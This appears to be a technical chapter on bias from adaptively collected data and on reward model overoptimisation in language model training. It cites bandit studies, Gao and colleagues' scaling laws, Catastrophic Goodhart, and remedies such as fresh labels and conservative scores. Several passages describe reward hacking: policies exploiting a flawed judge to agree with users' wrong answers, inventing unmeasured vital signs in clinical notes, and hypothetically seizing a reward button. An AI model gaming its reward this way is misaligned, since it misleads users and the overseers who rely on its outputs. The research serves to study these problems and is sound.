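Even perfectly accurate feedback can lead to the wrong limit if the learner decides which feedback to collect. The learner tends to retry options it overestimates and correct its mistake, but it may avoid options it underestimates and leave those estimates uncorrected. For example, a diner who has an unusually good first meal at a restaurant returns and discovers that the food is ordinary, but one who has a bad first meal may never go back and find out that the cook is usually better. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

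### A learner that gives up

Suppose a risky option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean reward is 0. The learner starts with an estimate V = 0 of that mean, uses a step size of 0.5, and chooses the risky option only while V is at least 0. Otherwise it chooses a safe option whose reward is always 0.

Each win moves V halfway to 1, so after k wins in a row V is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. A loss then moves it halfway to −1:

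½(1 − 1/2ᵏ) − ½ = −1/2ᵏ⁺¹

The result is negative for every k, so the learner always stops at its first loss.

| Wins before the first loss | Probability | Estimate before the loss | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/4 | −1/8 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 7/8 | −1/16 |

Multiplying each probability by its final estimate and adding up the products gives the expected final estimate:

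−(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = −1/3

Every learner ends up underrating an option that is exactly as good as the safe one, because its last reward from that option is always a loss and the delta rule gives the last reward the most weight. The individual rewards are unbiased. The learner gets one win on average before its loss, so its total reward averages zero.

This learner would seem to dislike risk, although nothing in its update rule penalises variable rewards. Increasing the payout for a win doesn't solve the problem. If a win paid 2, the option would be worth 0.5 per trial on average, but two losses in a row would always make V negative, and that will eventually happen.

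Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias against risky and new options, but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad. In the example, the estimate V can never end below −α, so a smaller step size α limits how far it can fall. However, half the learners still quit after one trial, because any loss from a starting estimate of 0 makes V negative. *Predator or provider?*, which models how wild animals learn whether people are dangerous, reports a similar effect. When the simulated animals gave more weight to recent encounters, they became more likely to avoid people permanently, even where few people were dangerous.

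### What restores the right limit

An option's estimate converges to its true mean reward if the learner keeps trying every option indefinitely and shrinks its step sizes on a Robbins-Monro schedule. The learner's decision to try an option depends only on past rewards, so the noise in each new reward is still an independent draw with mean 0. After n trials, the estimate is therefore the same as if an experimenter had scheduled those trials in advance.

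Shrinking steps alone are not enough. With steps of 1/n, V is the ordinary average of the rewards, and the learner quits when losses first outnumber wins. If it quits on trial n, the final estimate is −1/n. The expected final estimate is 1 − π/2, or about −0.57. This is worse than with constant steps because the first reward replaces the starting estimate.

The step size for each option also has to shrink with the number of times the learner has tried that option. Suppose the learner tries an option on trial t with probability 1/t, using a step size of 1/t. It will try the option infinitely often, but its steps after the first trial will add up to only about 0.6 on average, so the first reward can have a permanent effect.

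With constant steps, some bias remains even if the learner never stops exploring. Suppose it tries the risky option with probability ε whenever V is negative, and always when V is 0 or more. From one trial of the option to the next, V follows the same path as in a learner that always tries it. With a step size of 0.5, the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. But a negative value lasts for 1/ε rounds on average and any other value lasts for one, so the average estimate over time is

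(½ − ½ × 1/ε)/(1 + 1/ε) = −½(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

| Chance of trying the option when V is negative | Average estimate, α = 0.5 | Average estimate, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 10% | −0.41 | −0.05 |
| 1% | −0.49 | −0.06 |

For a small step size α, the bias is proportional to the width of the fluctuations, which is of order √α. Cutting the step size to a quarter therefore only halves the bias, as in the rules with a kink. A learner avoids this bias if it also observes the reward an option would have given when it chose something else.

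### Averages of adaptively collected data

The bias can arise even if the learner never avoids an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its payoffs has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7 per cent of the time. Ten new payoffs dilute a positive first average more than one new payoff dilutes a negative one, so a first average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3.

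Denrell proves that the same thing happens with the delta rule if the starting estimate is correct and a higher estimate leads to a larger second sample. Even an ideal Bayesian learner is partly affected. Its beliefs are unbiased when averaged over everything it might face, but with normal distributions, more than half of such learners end up with a belief below their prior mean. Learners with a poor first impression collect little further data and mostly keep that impression, while some learners with a good first impression lose it.

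Statisticians study this problem in *multi-armed bandits*, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown mean rewards. In the smallest case, which takes three rounds, two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The program tries each once, then retries whichever did better, choosing the first if they tie. The expected value of each option's average observed reward is 0.4375, below its true mean of 0.5. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that implies this result. It also proves that the bias is never positive for a wide class of programs that favour options with good results.

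Nie and colleagues simulated several such programs on rewards with a standard deviation of 1. After 8 to 40 rounds, the biases ranged from −0.25 to −0.37. A program that always chose the option with the highest average still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because it had permanently stopped choosing some options. The bias essentially disappeared in long runs for a program that chose at random a tenth of the time.

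A general formula explains the sign. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that for an option tried N times,

bias = −Cov(average reward, N)/E[N]

If good results lead to more trials, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. The total reward has no such bias, because its expected value is the true mean times the expected number of trials. An analyst who repeats the experiment many times can therefore recover the mean by dividing the total reward from all the repetitions by the total number of trials.

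Shin and colleagues also warn that other choices bias the estimate upward. If someone tries an option that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and stops at the first 1, the average reward has an expected value of 0.69. Picking the option with the best results also biases the estimate upward. If ten options have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each is tried once, the best result averages about 1.5. A program can therefore underestimate each option on average and still overestimate the one it recommends.

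The bias fades faster when the program explores more. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed UCB1, a standard program that adds a bonus to the average of each option it has rarely tried. By their formula, the bias for two equally good options that pay half the time is about 13 per cent of a standard error after 1,000 rounds and 10 per cent after a million. If a single option is best, the bias in its average is much smaller. For inferior options, the small number of trials matters more than the bias. Among programs of this type, halving the bias relative to the standard error requires exploration that loses about four times as much reward.

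The usual corrections have drawbacks too. Nie and colleagues removed the bias by taking two samples at each step, one to guide the program and one to estimate the mean. This method uses only half the data to estimate the mean, and it increased the average squared error in their short runs. A statistical correction that accounted for the selection rule left 2 to 18 per cent of the original bias in those runs, but it required the analyst to know the rule and to add noise to the program's choices.

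### Evidence from sparrows and people

Some animals settle on the worse option after bad early luck. In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues (2013) let house sparrows search for seeds in wells of coloured sand. Each yellow well contained one seed. One in ten green wells contained about 80 seeds and the rest had none, so green wells were eight times as rewarding on average, but a bird that searched five of them had a 59 per cent chance of finding nothing. Some sparrows came to prefer green, while others developed a significant preference for yellow. Differences in early success explained the split, and only what the birds found by searching for themselves mattered.

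People may hold false beliefs longer when the alternative to a good outcome is a loss. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), participants drew balls from two bags with the same 3:1 mix of two colours. They first saw 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, which led many to associate the more familiar bag with the more common colour. They then made 84 choices of their own. One colour won points in the first experiment, which had 300 participants, and one colour lost points in the second, which had 301.

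The table shows how much likelier participants thought the common colour was in the familiar bag, in percentage points. The true difference was zero.

| Outcome of a draw | Before the 84 choices | After the 84 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Usually a win | 10 | 4 |
| Usually no win | 13 | 2 |
| Usually no loss | 9 | 7 |
| Usually a loss | 14 | 1 |

The false belief remained statistically significant only when losses were rare. People who seldom lost had little reason to try the other bag, while frequent losses led people to try it and learn. The contrast between the two experiments is weaker evidence, because final beliefs of 4 and 7 points are not far apart.

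Limited sampling may not be the whole explanation either. When losses were rare, participants chose the supposedly better bag 60 per cent of the time, which leaves about 34 draws from the other. In 34 draws, a delta-rule learner with a step size of 0.1 would correct 97 per cent of an initial error in its estimate for that bag. However, 60 per cent is an average, and some participants may have hardly tried the other bag.

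### Rewards that respond to the policy

So far, the learner's choices have affected which rewards it sees but not how large they are. The rewards themselves can also respond. Suppose an app recommends a restaurant whenever its estimate V of diners' enjoyment is at least 0.5, and enjoyment depends on how many people come. Write m(V) for the average enjoyment when the estimate is V. The average correction is α(m(V) − V), which is zero only if

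V = m(V)

The estimate must therefore equal the average reward it brings about. If diners like a lively room, their enjoyment might be 0.8 with the recommendation and 0.2 without it, so two estimates meet this condition. An app that starts at 0.6 converges to 0.8, and one that starts at 0.3 converges to 0.2, and each app's prediction is correct. If diners instead dislike crowds, enjoyment might be 0.2 with the recommendation and 0.8 without it. No estimate then meets the condition, and the app's estimate hovers around 0.5, although average enjoyment is never 0.5.

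Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extended this analysis to agents that learn a value for each action. In one of their examples, a driverless car's careful driving looks safe and only slightly slower when it is tested on random days. But if other drivers know the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, which makes the trip slower and less safe.

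These environments are named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An open box holds 5, and a closed box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who knows its policy fills the closed box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. Taking only the closed box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Since taking both is worth 5 more whatever p is, the agent learns to do that, and p falls to 0. The agent then earns 5 each time, although it would earn 10 if its policy were always to take only the closed box.

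At this limit, the agent's values are accurate. Taking both boxes is worth 5, and taking only the closed box would be worth 0, because the predictor expects the agent to take both. The agent never learns the value of changing its policy, because it only learns values for single actions.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. An agent's final policy must be *ratifiable* if the policy converges, the agent's values become accurate, and the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any other, given that the agent follows that policy. Accurate values again require endless exploration and suitable step sizes. At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the transitions between states change continuously with the policy.

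More than one policy can be ratifiable. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself, and each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable. An agent that rarely chooses A at first will find B more rewarding and can end up always choosing B, which earns half as much as always choosing A.

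An agent may also never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses a city, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random exploration, can't settle on an even mix, so it keeps switching. Agents that choose more gradually, giving higher probability to better-valued actions, reliably converged in simulations of a similar problem, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, neither kind of agent seemed to converge. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither can, but have not proved it.

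Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*, describes the general theory for learners whose current estimates affect their data. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimates approach a set that the average corrections never move them out of, which may be a single point or a cycle. Borkar also notes that researchers often overlook that reducing the loss on the current data does not, in general, reduce the loss once the data have changed in response.

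### Retraining reward models on new outputs

A developer who has trained a language model with a reward model can collect comparisons of the new outputs and retrain the reward model on them. The language model's outputs then determine the data for the reward model, which is used to train the next version of the language model. If this process converges, the final reward model fits comparisons of the outputs it encourages.

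Retraining is good at removing overestimates. If people compared the spinning robot arm from Tien and colleagues' experiments with ordinary attempts, they would rate it lower, and the retrained reward model would probably do the same. But if the reward model underrates a kind of reply, the policy mostly stops writing it, and the new data contain little evidence to correct the mistake. For example, if the policy writes a concise reply only once in 10,000 samples, a new batch of 5,000 will probably contain none.

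This is the hot stove effect in a reward model, except that a neural network shares weights between kinds of reply, so comparisons of other replies can still change the score of the missing kind, in either direction. A developer can get direct evidence about the missing kind by including replies from older policies, other language models or prompts that ask for unusual styles. These replies serve the same purpose as the random trials in the bandit programs.

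Retraining can also change the ranking of replies that remain common. In the three-reply example of Shirali and colleagues, the top-ranked reply depends on how common reply 3 is. If the three are equally common, the reward model ranks reply 1 first and reply 3 last. A policy trained on these scores will write reply 3 less often, and once reply 3 makes up less than about 3.7 per cent of replies, retraining the reward model puts reply 2 first. Reply 2 has the highest mean value in this example, but retraining is not guaranteed to put the reply with the highest mean value first.

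When preferences form a cycle, retraining may never settle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If the policy writes almost only A, most comparisons between different replies involve A, and the retrained reward model ranks C first. Once the policy is trained to write C, the next reward model ranks B first, and training the policy to write B leads back to A. Each reward model correctly predicts which reply beats the current one. Keeping the old comparisons slows the cycle because each new batch changes the overall data less. If the policy wrote all three equally often, the reward model would score them equally, but training that always pushes toward the highest-scoring reply moves the policy away from equal frequencies.

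These two examples are calculations from assumed preferences. They show that retraining can change a ranking or lead to a cycle even when the raters make no errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Whether limits describe real training

Some writers on AI alignment doubt that we can learn much about trained agents by studying limits. Turner (2022) makes two objections in *Reward is not the optimization target*. One is that theorems about convergence to the best policy assume that the agent tries everything. If taking drugs would produce a huge reward, an algorithm covered by these theorems would eventually make the agent travel across the world to take them. But people can decide not to try drugs, and an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems "don't apply even a little" to real agents.

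The other objection is that the limit of a reward predictor does not determine what a policy trained on it will pursue. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot might later work out that pressing a button also produces reward but would weaken its interest in putting rubbish away. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner therefore advises developers to think about which habits of thought each reward will reinforce, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. The argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as those commonly used to train language models.

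Critics reply that training searches for policies that earn high reward. If an AI understands its situation well, it will earn more by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by completing the task, wherever the two differ. Training should then favour reward-seeking over time. Limited exploration protects against this only if reward and task completion almost never differ during training. An AI that can reason about how it is trained may also think of seeking reward without having found it by chance.

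The exploration objection holds for theorems that guarantee the best policy, but it doesn't rule out all reasoning from limits. The learner that quits after its first loss also has a limit, and the expected value of −1/3 accounts for its lack of exploration. Such a calculation requires knowing how the learner chooses what to try. That is much harder to specify for a large neural network, and the outcome may depend on early luck, as it did for the sparrows.

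Exploration also matters more for some reward errors than for others. If a reward model overrates long answers, a language model will write some long answers by chance, and training can reinforce them without any unusual exploration. But an action that the model would take once in a million samples has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100,000. Limiting results are therefore a better guide to common flaws in a reward than to rare opportunities such as seizing control of the reward button.

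The objection about goals depends on how the system uses its predictor. A program that scores several actions and takes the highest-scoring one acts directly on the predictor's values, so errors in the values the predictor converges to become errors in the program's choices. A policy trained with a reward model can run without that model after training. Its behavior then depends on what training reinforced, and the same rewards could have reinforced several different goals.

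## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned predictor

A reward predictor's average error describes the outputs it was tested on. A policy trained to raise the predicted reward writes different outputs, and favours those the predictor overrates. Optimising against a predictor that is accurate on average can therefore produce a bad policy.

### Selection favours overrated outputs

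Suppose a language model writes 100 replies of equal true worth, and each score is that worth plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The reply with the highest score is the one with the largest error. All 100 errors fall below xσ with probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. This probability is one half at x = 2.46, so the median of the largest error is 2.46σ. Its mean is slightly higher, about 2.51σ.

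| Number of replies | Average error of the top-scored reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

The errors of all the replies together still average zero, so a test on randomly chosen replies would find no bias.

If the replies also differ in true worth, selecting the one with the highest score does some good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for normally distributed worth and error. On average, a reply's true worth exceeds the mean by Var(worth)/(Var(worth) + Var(error)) times the amount its score does. If worth and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 replies scores 3.55 above the mean on average but is worth only 1.77 more than the mean. A perfect predictor would have found a reply worth 2.51 more than the mean. The chosen reply is worth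 less than its score suggests, but choosing from more replies never lowers its average worth.

A predictor that has reached the right limit does not have this fault. It predicts the average worth of all the replies it cannot distinguish, so it would give 100 equal replies the same score. In the second example, it would halve every score's distance from the mean, and the winner's score would on average equal its worth. Independent noise usually comes from too little data or from steps that are too large.

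### Rare outputs and coverage

Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on rare outputs. Suppose the original policy writes a good reply 99.9 per cent of the time and a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. The good reply has a true reward of 0 and the bad one −1. The predictor scores the good reply correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1. Its average absolute error on the original policy's replies is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises the predictor's score always writes the bad reply and gets a true reward of −1.

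If the bad reply were ten times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.0002 and the loss would stay the same. No matter how low the average error is, some data distribution allows a policy with high regret.

For any fixed distribution that includes every output, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. Let ε be the average absolute error and p the probability of the rarest output. Call the truly best output a and the highest-scored output b. Since b scores at least as high as a, the true loss from choosing b is at most the error on a plus the error on b. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least p, so

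regret ≤ ε/p

In the example, the bound is 0.002/0.001 = 2, and the actual loss is 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. For language models the guarantee has no practical value, because a 100-word reply in which each word has a probability of 1/10 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Usable bounds replace 1/p with a *coverage factor*, the largest factor by which the optimised policy can make an output more common than it was in the data. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove that regret is at most half the product of the optimisation pressure, the coverage factor and the variance of the error on the data. Their regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and their coverage factor also covers the policies between the one trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the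 true reward. No learning method can remove the dependence on coverage in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that for every learner, there is a true reward for which regret is at least of order √(coverage × average squared error).

Optimisation can favour bad outputs even when score and worth are positively correlated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with two common outputs, each with a probability of 49 per cent, and one rare output with a probability of 2 per cent. The learned reward ranks the common outputs correctly but gives the highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three. The reward looks informative on ordinary data, but optimisation shifts probability to the rare output.

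### What a divergence penalty fixes

Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new policy's outputs. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The pressure β is one divided by the weight on the penalty. The formula gives these results for the example with one good and one bad reply.

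| Pressure β | Share of bad replies | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 | −0.129 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 2.92 | −0.523 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.43 | −0.957 |

A strong penalty keeps the damage small. But the policy ends up worse than it started at every penalty setting, because the only difference in the predictor's scores favours the worse option.

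*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a general bound on how much the average gap between predicted and true reward can change. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M√(KL/2), which is 0.2 when M = 2 and the KL divergence is 0.02. The bound does not guarantee any improvement in the task. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because training still maximises the same faulty reward over a smaller set of policies.

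The penalty is more useful when the predictor ranks ordinary replies well and makes its worst mistakes on replies very different from these. In that case, moving the policy a short distance from the original actually improves its replies, but moving it further undoes the improvement.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring this rise and fall requires the true reward of many outputs, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

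They used two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 replies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the pressure above. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

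Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. It acted like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

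"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α mostly to selection on noise, which slows the gains but could not alone make the curve turn down. It attributes the β term, which turns gains into losses, mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data.

The gold model supplied the labels and also defined the truth, so the design leaves out any gap between human labels and what people really want. Any such gap adds to the measured effect. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

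### Newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 99.0 per cent for log M. However, log M fitted the larger proxies significantly worse than √(log M) when the labels had no noise.

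Returns from data therefore diminish quickly, since √(log M) is only 40 per cent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. Aouad and colleagues derive the form from a model in which the true rewards of replies are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect predictor. For the best of 100 replies the limit is 2.69σ, close to the 2.51σ that a perfect predictor achieves. A second limit, of order σ√(2 log M), applies because the comparisons contain limited information about which reply is best. The two limits suggest letting the divergence grow with log M, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. The model ignores what a network learns about one reply from comparisons of others, so the good fit is better evidence for the form of the law than for the explanation.

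Overoptimisation also appears when performance is measured by correct answers instead of a gold model's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter language model and used a reward model to select one. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 per cent on harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent on a set of varied reasoning tasks.

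Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation pressure on a model with 27 billion parameters. The model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge model instructed to reward agreement with the user scored its answers. The policy was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time without optimisation. The penalised optimum was wrong 6.4, 12.6, 37.7 and 89.5 per cent of the time at pressures of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Because the judge's flaw was deliberate, these results show how fast optimisation can magnify an error on rare answers, but not how often judges have such errors.

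### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are not rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

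The construction makes outputs with extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the predictor's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and does not depend on true worth. For any large threshold t, let the new policy give outputs with errors above t a total probability of 10/t, keeping relative probabilities the same within the groups above and below t. The outputs above t have an average error of 1.5t, so they add about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the average predicted reward.

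| Threshold t | New share of extreme outputs | Gain in predicted reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

Replacing the 10 with a larger number increases the gain, and raising the threshold again makes the divergence negligible. The true reward does not change, because the extreme outputs are worth no more than any others. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average error by at most 0.07.

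The penalty fails because the KL divergence averages only the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. The Rényi divergence of order 2 instead averages that ratio before taking the logarithm. In the example, it rises from 9.2 to 16.1 as t goes from 100 to 100,000. Simulations in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. With heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed, while higher-order Rényi penalties made the true reward track the predicted reward more closely.

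Kwa and colleagues proved that if worth and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true worth has no upper limit, true reward instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This result depends on independence. In the example with the rare bad reply, the errors never exceed 2, but optimisation still did harm because the overrated reply was also the worst. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a heavy-tailed case with dependent errors in which selection drives average true worth down to its minimum instead of leaving it unchanged.

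Current reward models do not seem to produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues used one widely used reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and raise its average score by less than 0.03. However, they tested only two reward models, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Capping the scores rules out the unlimited gains, but errors below the cap remain.

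### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

The most direct remedy is to label the kinds of output that optimisation produces. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which answers to label, and replaced the judge's score with the truth for every labelled answer. One way, *envelope sampling*, starts from the outputs of the policy optimised against the judge and gives extra weight to those that are still rare.

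| Source of 256 labelled answers | Wrong answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| No labels | 37.7% |
| Original policy | 33.5% |
| Policy optimised against the judge | 4.8% |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% |

Labels from the original policy would eventually have led the predictor to the right limit, but too slowly to make much practical difference. Collecting one label for every answer took more than 14,000 draws from that policy, compared with 1,055 from the optimised policy and 450 from the envelope.

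A second experiment used clinical notes. The judge rewarded complete notes, so optimisation taught the policy to invent vital signs that nobody had measured. Another model then revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the original policy, 29 of 192 new notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The count was 1 when they came from the optimised policy and 4 when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model stood in for the physicians, so these counts depend on its judgement.

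Labelling samples from the optimised policy works less well when the predictor overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so the labels corrected that error but not the other three. Envelope sampling removed nearly all the regret with 64 labels.

Further rounds of labelling can expose the remaining errors. From their fitted curve, Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward, so four rounds would add only twice as much as two. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score became negative at high divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive if each round restarted from the original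 policy. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

If the predictor converges to the wrong rewards because it has too few features, fresh labels can also improve the result by giving more weight to the outputs that now matter. They cannot correct the raters' systematic errors.

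### Conservative scores

A remedy that needs fewer resources is to lower the score of outputs the predictor has little evidence about. For a linear predictor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty from the worst case over a range of plausible weights. The penalty is proportional to how far an output lies from ordinary ones, relative to how much ordinary outputs vary in that direction. For a deviation of 1 in a feature, the penalty is ten times as large if the feature usually varies by 0.1 as it is if the feature usually varies by 1.

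Yu and colleagues used a second network for the same purpose. They trained it to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers to school mathematics questions, so a large error by the network on a new answer suggested that the answer was unusual. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. They also tried ignoring the score and choosing the answer on which the network's error was smallest.

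| Task | Score minus penalty, peak | With 512 answers | Penalty alone, peak | With 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

At 512 answers, the penalty added nearly 10 percentage points on both the first and third tasks compared with the plain reward model. But on the two tasks outside the second network's training data, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model's score. So part of the benefit may come from choosing typical answers, which are perhaps more often correct, rather than from a better estimate of reward.

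*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model more cautious by training it further to give doubtful replies lower scores. A policy trained against this model resisted overoptimisation even without a KL penalty.

Conservative scoring helps when the predictor would converge to the right reward with more data but hasn't yet. It penalises replies unlike those in the training data. This protects the policy where data are scarce, but it also rejects some good, unusual replies. It does little when the data themselves lead the predictor to the wrong reward. If a reward model learned to prefer long replies from 100,000 comparisons, long replies are common in its data and receive no penalty.

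### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the predictor unchanged but limits how far the policy can exploit it. In Yu and colleagues' results, stopping at the best number of answers would have avoided losses of 7.8 percentage points on school mathematics and 15.6 on the varied tasks, but it would still have done worse than the conservative score on all three tasks. With the single rare bad reply, it is best not to optimise at all.

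Finding the peak requires some measure of true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the peak in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the learned and intended objectives. The fitted curves weaken this claim for familiar settings, since Gao and colleagues used them to predict results far beyond their data, but they had a gold score to fit. A developer can approximate a gold score by having experts check a sample of answers. With 500 checked answers at each stage, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 79 to 71 per cent. Such a check would almost certainly miss a disastrous output that appears once in a million replies.

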